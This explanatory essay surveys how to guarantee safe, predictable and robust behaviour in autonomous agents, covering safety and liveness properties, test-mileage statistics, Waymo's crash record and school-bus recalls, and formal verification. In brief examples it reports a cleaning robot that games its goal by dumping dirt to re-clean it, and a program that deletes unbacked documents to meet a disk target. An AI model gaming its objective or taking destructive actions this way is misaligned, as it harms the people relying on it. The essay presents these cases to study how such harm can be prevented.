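# Guaranteeing safe, predictable and robust behaviour in autonomous agents that share an environment

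## What is an autonomous agent, and what does it mean to guarantee its behaviour?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its environment and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without step-by-step instruction. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, warehouse carts that find their own way between the shelves, and programs that take a task in plain English and carry it out by searching the web, running code and sending emails. The newest of these programs run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such agents as systems with persistent objectives that perceive, plan over many steps, act through tools and adapt to the results. The definition also includes human oversight, which describes how these agents ought to run more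 than what they are.

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to guarantee that autonomous agents behave safely. This is hard because nobody fixes an agent's choices in advance, and because other agents act in the same environment.

Two delivery robots from different manufacturers work in a hospital. One carries medicines to a ward, and the other brings laundry back. They meet head-on in a corridor just wide enough for them to pass if they keep to opposite sides.

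Each robot has a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) for every situation it can encounter. The usual mathematical model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A good policy in this model earns a high total reward on average, with later rewards counting for less. Maximising average reward does not guarantee that a harmful event never happens, since a robot may accept a small chance of a crash in return for faster deliveries.

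The model no longer fits when a second robot is in the corridor, because the next state now depends on what both robots do. The function becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), and each robot has its own reward. Qi and colleagues call this larger model by its standard name, a Markov game. The maker of the medicine robot controls a₁ but not a₂. The corridor is a shared environment because several agents, human or artificial, change its state and no single designer controls them all.

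### Safety and liveness

The hospital wants its robots never to collide, and it wants each one to reach its destination. Computer scientists call the first requirement a safety property (something bad never happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens). Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977 for programs that run side by side, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it exact.

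A run of a system can be modelled as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy P. For example, "the robots never collide" is a safety property, because nothing the robots do after a collision can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies P. "The robot eventually reaches the ward" is a liveness property, because even a robot that has stood still for an hour may still get there.

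"The robot reaches the ward within five minutes" is a safety property, although it sounds like liveness, because once the robot misses the deadline, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement. Most requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot touches nothing until it reaches the ward, and it does reach the ward" joins a safety property, touching nothing before arrival, with a liveness property, eventually arriving.

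The distinction between safety and liveness matters in practice because they need different proofs, as Alpern and Schneider explain in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986). To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, that every permitted step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of floor tiles between the robot and the ward.

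The halves also pull against each other. The easiest way never to collide is never to move. If both robots stop whenever something stands in front of them, they can end up nose to nose, each waiting for the other, with the safety property intact and neither delivery made. Engineers call this a deadlock. (Alpern and Schneider file "the system never deadlocks" under safety, because a deadlock is a definite event that nothing later undoes. The liveness property that fails here is the one about arriving.)

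Robots in laboratories do get stuck like this, usually in doorways and corridors. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) presents a controller with separate mechanisms for preventing collisions and for detecting and preventing standoffs, and reports trials on real robots in a doorway, a hallway and a corridor intersection. Symmetrical encounters are the awkward case, such as when two robots approach the same point at nearly the same speed. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) resolves this with a small change of speed, so that one robot clears the point before the other arrives.

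### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a conditional claim. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Some invented numbers for the corridor show how much a guarantee depends on its assumptions.

Suppose each robot travels at no more than 1 metre per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds, and brakes at no less than 1 metre per second squared. After detecting an obstacle, it travels at most 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and at most another 0.5 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration) before it stops. One robot therefore needs at most 0.7 metres to stop, and two approaching head-on need at most 1.4 metres between them. If each robot detects the other before the gap closes to 1.4 metres and brakes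 in response, they will not collide.

Here ψ is "they never collide" and φ is everything else, including the top speed, the reaction time, the grip of the floor and the range of the sensors. φ also includes the claim that the laundry robot will brake too. If it doesn't, it will run into the medicine robot even though the medicine robot stopped correctly. In a shared environment, a large part of φ usually consists of claims about what other agents will do. Conventions for who goes first also depend on the other agents. *LiveNet* (2024) reviews several of these conventions, such as letting the rightmost robot move first, and finds that they often falter when the other agents are unpredictable and may not cooperate.

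The braking argument gives the strongest kind of guarantee, because ψ holds for every robot behaviour that φ permits, rather than only with some probability.

Often the best available claim is probabilistic. If the sensor misses an oncoming robot once in 10,000 meetings, and everything else in φ holds, then a single meeting passes without a collision with a probability of at least 99.99%. Over 10,000 independent meetings, however, the chance of at least one miss is about 63%, so such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per meeting, per day or over the robot's lifetime. When the agent has learned its policy from data, the claim is commonly that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. Russell and colleagues were unimpressed by such results for agents because the theorems mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, such as a lone agent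 that sees the full state of its world, and needed prohibitively large samples even there.

A guarantee can also rest on a record of use. The robots have met 50,000 times without touching, so the hospital infers that they will continue to avoid contact. Regulators use such evidence too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers collect data from vehicles on the road as evidence of how safely the driving system performs in service. The φ for this inference is that future meetings will resemble past ones, which the record cannot establish. That assumption fails once the hospital buys a third robot from a new supplier. This is logically the weakest of the guarantees, but unlike the others it reflects causes of failure that nobody thought to include in a model.

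### Predictability and robustness

People often use "safe", "predictable" and "robust" as if they came as a package. The corridor robots show that they do not.

Predictability is how well someone can tell beforehand what an agent will do, so it depends on who is predicting. The designer has the source code, the logs and perhaps a simulator, while the other robot, or a nurse with a trolley, has only what is visible from the far end of the corridor. If the medicine robot gives way whenever its battery is more than half full, its designer can forecast every encounter from the battery reading, but its behaviour looks random to the laundry robot, which cannot see the battery. An agent can also be more predictable to the people around it than to its designer. A robot that learns on the job may start passing on the left, and the night staff will know this within a week, but the designer, who supplied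 only the learning program and never visited the hospital, will not.

Neither sort of predictability makes a robot safe. A robot that always drives down the middle of the corridor at full speed and never yields is completely predictable to everyone, but it is dangerous. Conversely, a robot that always keeps its braking distance may pick a side at random, sometimes back up, and sometimes wait for forty seconds with no visible cause. It never hits anything, so its safety property holds, but nobody can make sense of its behaviour. This disrupts everyone else's plans and quite possibly violates the liveness property, since the laundry robot cannot choose a side until it can predict which side will be free.

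Robustness is a separate property, and it can be measured by how far conditions can depart from those assumed before the guarantee fails. The robots that respond at a gap of 1.4 metres have no margin, so they collide on a freshly mopped floor, where the brakes grip less well. In a pair that responds at 2 metres, each robot has a full metre in which to stop. Its deceleration can fall from 1 to 0.625 metres per second squared, a loss of more than a third of its braking power, before the two touch. Both pairs are equally predictable, to their designers and to each other. The baffling robot could have a wide margin too, if it did its odd manoeuvres at a generous distance.

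### Verification, validity and the operational design domain

A checked proof of the braking guarantee addresses verification but not validity, two questions that Russell and colleagues separate and that are still easy to confuse. Verification is about whether the system meets its specification, which they put as "Did I build the system right?" Validity is about whether a system that meets its specification is free of unwanted behaviour and consequences, or "Did I build the right system?"

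A verified agent can still go wrong because φ is false in the real world, as on the mopped floor. It can also go wrong while satisfying ψ. Russell and colleagues cite an example from a well-known textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor was. In the corridor, a requirement that the two robots never touch each other leaves out the patients, so a robot could satisfy it while swerving into a wheelchair.

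In a mixed case, the robot satisfies ψ while φ is false, and the combination causes harm. For example, the designers might require the robot to wait behind any obstacle because they assume that obstacles move on. If someone parks a linen cage in the corridor for the weekend, the robot waits behind it until Monday, blocking a fire door.

We cannot prove that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour, because the proof would need a separate formal definition of "desirable", which nobody has. Russell and colleagues add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. A validity problem therefore needs people to look at the behaviour and judge it.

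The other half of the formula, φ, corresponds to what engineers call the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions under which a system should work safely. The European Commission regulation defines it for vehicles as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including limits of environment, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ISO's standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) covers both the static and the dynamic attributes of those conditions. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) use a car to illustrate their method of specifying the domain, but mean it to apply broadly to functions that run without direct human supervision. For the medicine robot, the domain might be ground-floor corridors, dry floors, 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and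 other robots that travel at no more than 1 metre per second and brake when they should.

That last item, the behaviour of others, is easy to leave out, but regulators now ask for something like it. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must describe other road users and the traffic context along with the roads and the weather. The draft also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A car that has stopped properly when another car hits it meets this requirement, as the medicine robot would, because it did not cause the collision. A related UN regulation is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than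 a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

The domain can include what an agent is permitted to do as well as what it can physically do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that could physically manage a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. Once the robot is outside the domain, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses, however capable the robot is, so describing the domain is not enough. Guidance from the University of York asks developers of vehicles to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by minimising the risk, typically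 by stopping.

### How the topic formed

Work on these questions began in several fields at once. In research on planning programs, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked in 1994 how to stop a program from doing harm while pursuing its goal. In multi-agent research, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 1995 how rules fixed in advance could keep robots out of one another's way, and in 2000 Diana Gordon studied agents that keep learning after they have been verified. Gordon later co-edited *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009), which came out of workshops held from 2004 to 2006. Its 22 papers range from medical "guardian agents" to the software of a spacecraft experiment. One section covers predictability and unpredictability together, since a guard agent may do better if an intruder cannot predict its rounds. Meanwhile, control theorists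 and roboticists worked on the same problem for machines with mass and momentum, and arguments about stopping distances like the one in the corridor come from their work.

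## Why ask for guarantees when systems can be tested?

A good record of use is reason enough to trust most machines. The hospital could rely on its robots' record instead of the braking proof, but testing them long enough to find very rare, very bad failures may be impossible.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a driverless car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour of driving, and its makers test it for 1/p hours, long enough to expect one such accident. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that the test will often record none. If the hours are independent, the chance of no fatal accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). For p below 0.1, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), so this chance is at least e^(−2), or about 13.5%. For small p it is actually close to e^(−1), about 37%. More than a third of such cars would therefore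 pass, and their test results would look the same as those of a car that never crashes.

Three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles, so a developer would have to test a car over more than that distance to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The researchers doubted that the public would accept a machine that was only as safe as a person. They proposed a target a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, which they likened to the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in mid-air. Testing a car against that target would take 30 billion miles of driving.

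By their own lemma, though, 1/p hours without a failure is weak evidence that the failure rate is below p. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much longer the test should be. After n independent trials with no failure, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the largest failure rate p that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

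On US roads, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). Kalra and Paddock reach the same number in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their estimate that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. It is about nine times Mobileye's 30 million miles, because requiring 95% confidence triples the distance, and using the actual US death rate, which is about a third of Mobileye's round figure for human drivers, triples it again. A single death on the way, even one that another driver caused, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

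Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

Within days, Bishop (2016) replied with *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers that suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, and driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that stop crashes from killing people. From RAND's graph, Bishop estimated that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

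This works if a driverless car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distrust a similar inference from "disengagements", in which a human safety driver takes over to prevent an accident. They argue that a car can have few disengagements by driving on empty roads, and that near-accidents probably do not predict accidents in rare, difficult cases. They also object to testing cars on a fixed list of scenarios, because developers may tune a car to pass those scenarios without making it better at handling others.

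Software updates are a particular problem for testing self-driving cars. If an engineer changes one line of the planning code, the change may introduce a new way to fail, so the count of test miles has to start again. Traffic recorded during the old test is not much help, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a car that behaved differently, and a simulator only helps if it reproduces those reactions.

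### Waymo's record

Ten years later, one fleet had nearly reached the 275 million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so its total had probably passed 350 million by December. At that pace, it covers Paddock's 1.3 million miles in under three days and 275 million in about 16 months, but 30 billion would still take more than 140 years.

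Distances that looked impossible in 2016 are now routine, but nearly all of these miles came after Waymo opened its service to the public, so passengers and everyone else on the road took part in the test. Kalra and Paddock's argument still holds on this point, because they had asked for evidence before release.

Waymo calculates that its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

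The comparison between Waymo's taxis and human drivers depends on the benchmark. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and dividing crashes by everyone's total mileage would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. They include Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

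Waymo has a decent answer to the obvious objection that it is assessing its own safety. It must report its crashes to the federal regulator, it publishes the data behind the comparison, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

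The complaint about who the human drivers are is harder to answer. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars, and a sober, attentive person in a new car would also do better than it. Waymo accepts that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive. The closest comparison is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk driving. The benchmark also does not account for the time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

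Waymo does not yet compare its cars with human drivers on deaths, and the rule of three explains why. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about 5% of the time and no more than one about 20% of the time, so even a very good record would be barely convincing. The same problem appears when Waymo splits the figures by city. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. But the benchmark predicts only about two, and average human drivers would have none over that distance roughly 15% of the time.

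For deaths, the company cites a simulation instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

The 271 million miles also pool every software release since the service began. Waymo reasonably argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and the recent releases carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. Even so, most of those releases no longer run on any car. The record is evidence about the next release only if Waymo's development process keeps producing software as good as the earlier releases. To decide whether a release is safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.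 It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that the process works.

### The stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped for these buses but sometimes drove on too soon.

The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of the way while children were still getting on or off.

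Austin's school district documented 19 violations that autumn. In one, NPR reports, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The earliest Atlanta cases predate the August release, so the fault in the recall report probably does not account for all of them. Nobody was hurt. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, its staff concluded that other such incidents had very likely happened already, because the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

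Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told the regulator of five more incidents in November. The district had counted a 20th citation by 1 December.

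A Waymo car passed a school bus again on 12 January 2026, for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop correctly for the bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further violation in Austin on 25 March.

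In November 2026 the regulator opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and was opened because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three, how strong this evidence is depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met in those months, which include the summer holidays.

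None of the violations in the recall caused a collision, so the crash figures don't include them. A fleet could drive past every stopped school bus it met and keep its 95% figure until it hit a child. That figure is an average over all the cars' driving, very little of which takes place beside a school bus.

Waymo and the Austin district were in effect arguing about different claims. The district wanted the cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo refused, and the company answered questions about the investigation by citing its overall record on injuries. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its chief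 safety officer said that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Even if that is true, it is not the guarantee the district asked for. It may also be a modest improvement, since people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January.

Another reason to hold a fleet to a stricter standard than a human driver on this point is that a software defect can affect every car, while a person who misjudges school buses is only one driver on one route. According to the recall report, 100% of the recalled Waymo vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the same program. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman asks what should make a company withdraw its cars once it has proof that its software breaks a traffic rule, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in them instead.

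Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. After its cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in April and May 2026, the company stopped using freeways and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June, according to a recall report filed with NHTSA (2026). In early November three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California then barred the company from all its freeways, citing "recurring incursions", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports. Meanwhile the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The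 cars were getting better on average but still could not be relied on to stay out of construction zones.

### What a proof would have caught

"The car never moves off while it detects a school bus with its stop arm out" is a safety property, and trying to prove it might well have stopped the August release. When two aims conflicted, the software ranked getting out of the bus's way above staying put. Waymo's remedy reverses that ranking. An engineer with a model of the car's decision-making could have searched it for any state in which the car moves off with a stop arm in view, and should have found one before any car received the update. The engineer could also repeat the search for every new release using some computer time, whereas road testers would have to start their count again. This assumes that the model is faithful to the software and small enough to search, which is a strong assumption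 for a modern driving system.

The same proof would not have helped on 12 January. The car waited until a person told it, wrongly, that there was no bus with active signals. It could then move off without violating the property, which covers only buses that the car detects. The assumption that remote workers answer correctly failed, and reasoning about the software would not have revealed how often they answer wrongly. Someone has to measure that, along with how often the cameras miss a stop arm in the rain.

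Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want to use both proof and testing. They concede that they cannot guarantee zero accidents, since a boxed-in car can do nothing if another car swerves into it. Instead, they would use rules about safe distances to prove that the planning software never causes an accident. They would test the sensors against recorded data, which is possible because what a camera sees depends much less on how the car drives than the results of planning do.

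They estimate that this cuts the data needed from 10⁹ hours to about 10⁵, or 3 million miles, which is less than a week's driving for Waymo today. Much of the reduction comes from having separate sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each of two systems misses something dangerous once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will miss it only about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can therefore test each system to the easier standard and multiply the failure rates. But heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If just one failure in a hundred is shared, both systems will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

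## Why does autonomy make guarantees harder?

Engineers have long proved properties of the programs that run lifts and railway signals. The designer of such a program decides in advance what it will do in each situation, and engineers can check those decisions. The designer of an autonomous agent instead supplies a goal and lets the agent choose the steps. Because the agent may choose steps that nobody thought of, the designer has to define in advance what makes a step unacceptable, then check choices the agent has not yet made. If the agent also learns, this checking has to continue for as long as it does. These difficulties arise even when the agent has its environment to itself.

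### Saying what counts as harm

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a program told to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In another example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. Both agents carry out their orders, but the orders left out requirements that a human worker would have taken for granted.

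The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version that a program could check. They considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world by how good it is, but the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Instead, they let the user write two kinds of constraint, and the agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal within them.

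Their agent is a classical planner. It starts with a description W₀ of the world and a list of actions with their effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions A₁, …, Aₙ that achieves a goal G. Wⱼ describes the world after the jth action. A sequence satisfies the constraint dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

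where W ⊨ C means that C follows from the description W. In other words, every instance of C that held at the start must still hold after each step. The agent need not make C true where it was false. If C says that a user's files are private, the agent must not expose any of them, but it can ignore a file that was already public. Because of this, no set of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, since an agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing. For constraints that require the agent to make things true, no algorithm can always tell whether a set is consistent.

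The weaker constraint, restore(C), requires that

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The restore constraint applies only to the final state Wₙ, so a program may decompress old mail files to search them as long as it compresses them again afterwards. The constraint does not apply where the goal itself requires C to be false. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's orders and the user's orders above restore. The disk program must therefore refuse an order to free space if it can do so only by deleting documents without a backup, but it will carry out an order even if that means leaving one file uncompressed.

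To protect the documents, the user writes a dont-disturb constraint in which C is "f is on tape, or f still exists as a file". Whenever the planner considers a new action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out the condition R under which the effect would violate the constraint. For the action of deleting paper.tex, R is "paper.tex is not on tape". Unless R is certain to be false, the planner must make one of four repairs:

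- Disavow the effect, if it was already true at the start. If paper.tex never existed, deleting it does no damage.
- Confront the effect, if it happens only under some condition, by making that condition false before the action. Emptying a trash folder deletes paper.tex only if the file is in the folder, so the planner can move it out first.
- Evade the violation, by ensuring that R is false after the action. Here the planner would copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
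- Refuse to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

In the example, paper.tex exists and the delete command removes it unconditionally, so the planner has to copy the file to tape or leave it alone. Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, because refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much further for one that works, or may never stop.

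For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and then adds steps to clean up. It checks those steps too, because wiping a worktop can drop crumbs on the floor. If it cannot clean up one mess, it gives up and moves on to the next. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the planner may already have chosen an action with irreversible effects when another action would have worked without them. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they tried, and they point out that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to undo.

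The resulting guarantee depends on strong assumptions. We must assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, and that only the agent changes the environment. We must also assume that each action happens all at once, with a single predictable result, and that its description lists everything it changes.

The guarantee depends most on that last assumption. Suppose the disk program copies paper.tex to tape at noon, the author adds a paragraph at 12:05, and the program deletes the file at 12:10. The new paragraph is lost, but according to the planner's description of the world, the constraint still holds. The definition of harm also fails, because it compares the world after each step with the world at the start and attributes every difference to the agent. If the author deletes a different document that has no backup, the comparison attributes a violation to the program,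 even though the program never touched that document.

Weld and Etzioni say the most important assumptions to weaken are that the world is static and that information is complete. They also consider harm through inaction. Their constraints could specify whose actions they cover, so that the agent would tidy up after one person, such as Sam, or after everyone. But the agent would not know what Sam was trying to do or when Sam had finished, and it might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working.

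Even in a static world, the constraints protect only what someone thought to list. A program that only deletes documents that have a backup may still delete one that its owner needs in the next ten minutes. This is another instance of the validity problem, which Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have solved. They present their two constraints as an illustration of the technical issues, and the paper's main purpose, as its subtitle suggests, was to get other researchers to work on those issues.

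### Harm that comes later

Even with a perfect definition of harm, an agent could still go wrong by checking its actions one at a time. The medicine robot from the hospital corridor travels at 1 metre per second and needs 0.7 metres to stop. Suppose it is 0.9 metres from a parked linen cage that it cannot steer around, and it carries on for another 0.3 seconds. It touches nothing in that time, so the action passes a check for collisions. But it is now 0.6 metres away, so the robot can no longer avoid hitting the cage.

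States like this one, from which the agent cannot avoid eventual harm, form what Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the losing set in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. If there are finitely many states, a program can find this set by working backwards. It starts with the harmful states and repeatedly adds every state in which all available actions lead into the set, until there are none left to add. An agent that starts outside the losing set can then stay safe by always choosing an action that keeps it outside.

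Proving that a robot is safe means showing that no run can take it from a starting state to a harmful one. Whether such a run exists is called a reachability question. A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states, and a procedure for answering this question may never finish. The standard model for such a machine is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", variables that change continuously within each mode, and rules for switching between modes.

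No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved this in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, even for automata that have only clocks running at the same speed and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. They used two-counter machines, which are programs that store two whole numbers and can only add one, subtract one or test for zero. These programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether one of them will halt. Henzinger and colleagues showed how to turn any such program into an automaton that reaches a particular state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether an automaton reaches a state could therefore also decide whether any of these programs halts, which is impossible.

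They also identified a class of automata for which an algorithm does exist. In this class, each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits. For example, a water level might fall by 2 to 4 centimetres per second while a valve is open. The system never compares variables that have different limits, and whenever a variable's limits change, the variable gets a new value that doesn't depend on the old one. A robot breaks the last rule whenever it stops, because the limits on its speed change but its position stays the same.

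This means that no general-purpose checker can give the right answer every time, although individual robots can still be proved safe, as the braking argument in the corridor showed with a few lines of arithmetic. Practical tools therefore calculate a set that is larger than the set of reachable states but certain to include all of them. If the larger set contains no harmful state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe, because it might never reach that state.

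### Verifying decisions instead of outcomes

A reachability calculation also needs a model of everything that affects the outcome. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that nobody will ever have a precise model of the real world. It proposes verifying what the agent decides given its beliefs, not what happens next.

The method is for systems in which a separate decision-making program sits above the ordinary controllers. In an unmanned aircraft, for instance, this program chooses the destination and an autopilot flies there. The program keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, its goals and its intentions, which are the goals it is currently pursuing. A "belief" here is just an entry in a list of facts, added from the sensors or from the program's own reasoning.

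*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) shows how this changes the property that engineers prove. It replaces the usual safety property □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, the liveness property "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good happens".

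They check these properties by model checking, which searches all the reachable states of a system for one where a property fails. Their model checker runs the agent's actual code and tries every combination of reports the sensors could send, so it needs no assumptions about which reports are likely. The search is manageable because the decision-making program rarely uses exact measurements. Instead, it receives on/off alerts, such as whether a reading has crossed a threshold.

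One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that it never believes it can leave an area unless it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty. This property still holds if the robot leaves behind a survivor buried under rubble where its sensors cannot detect them.

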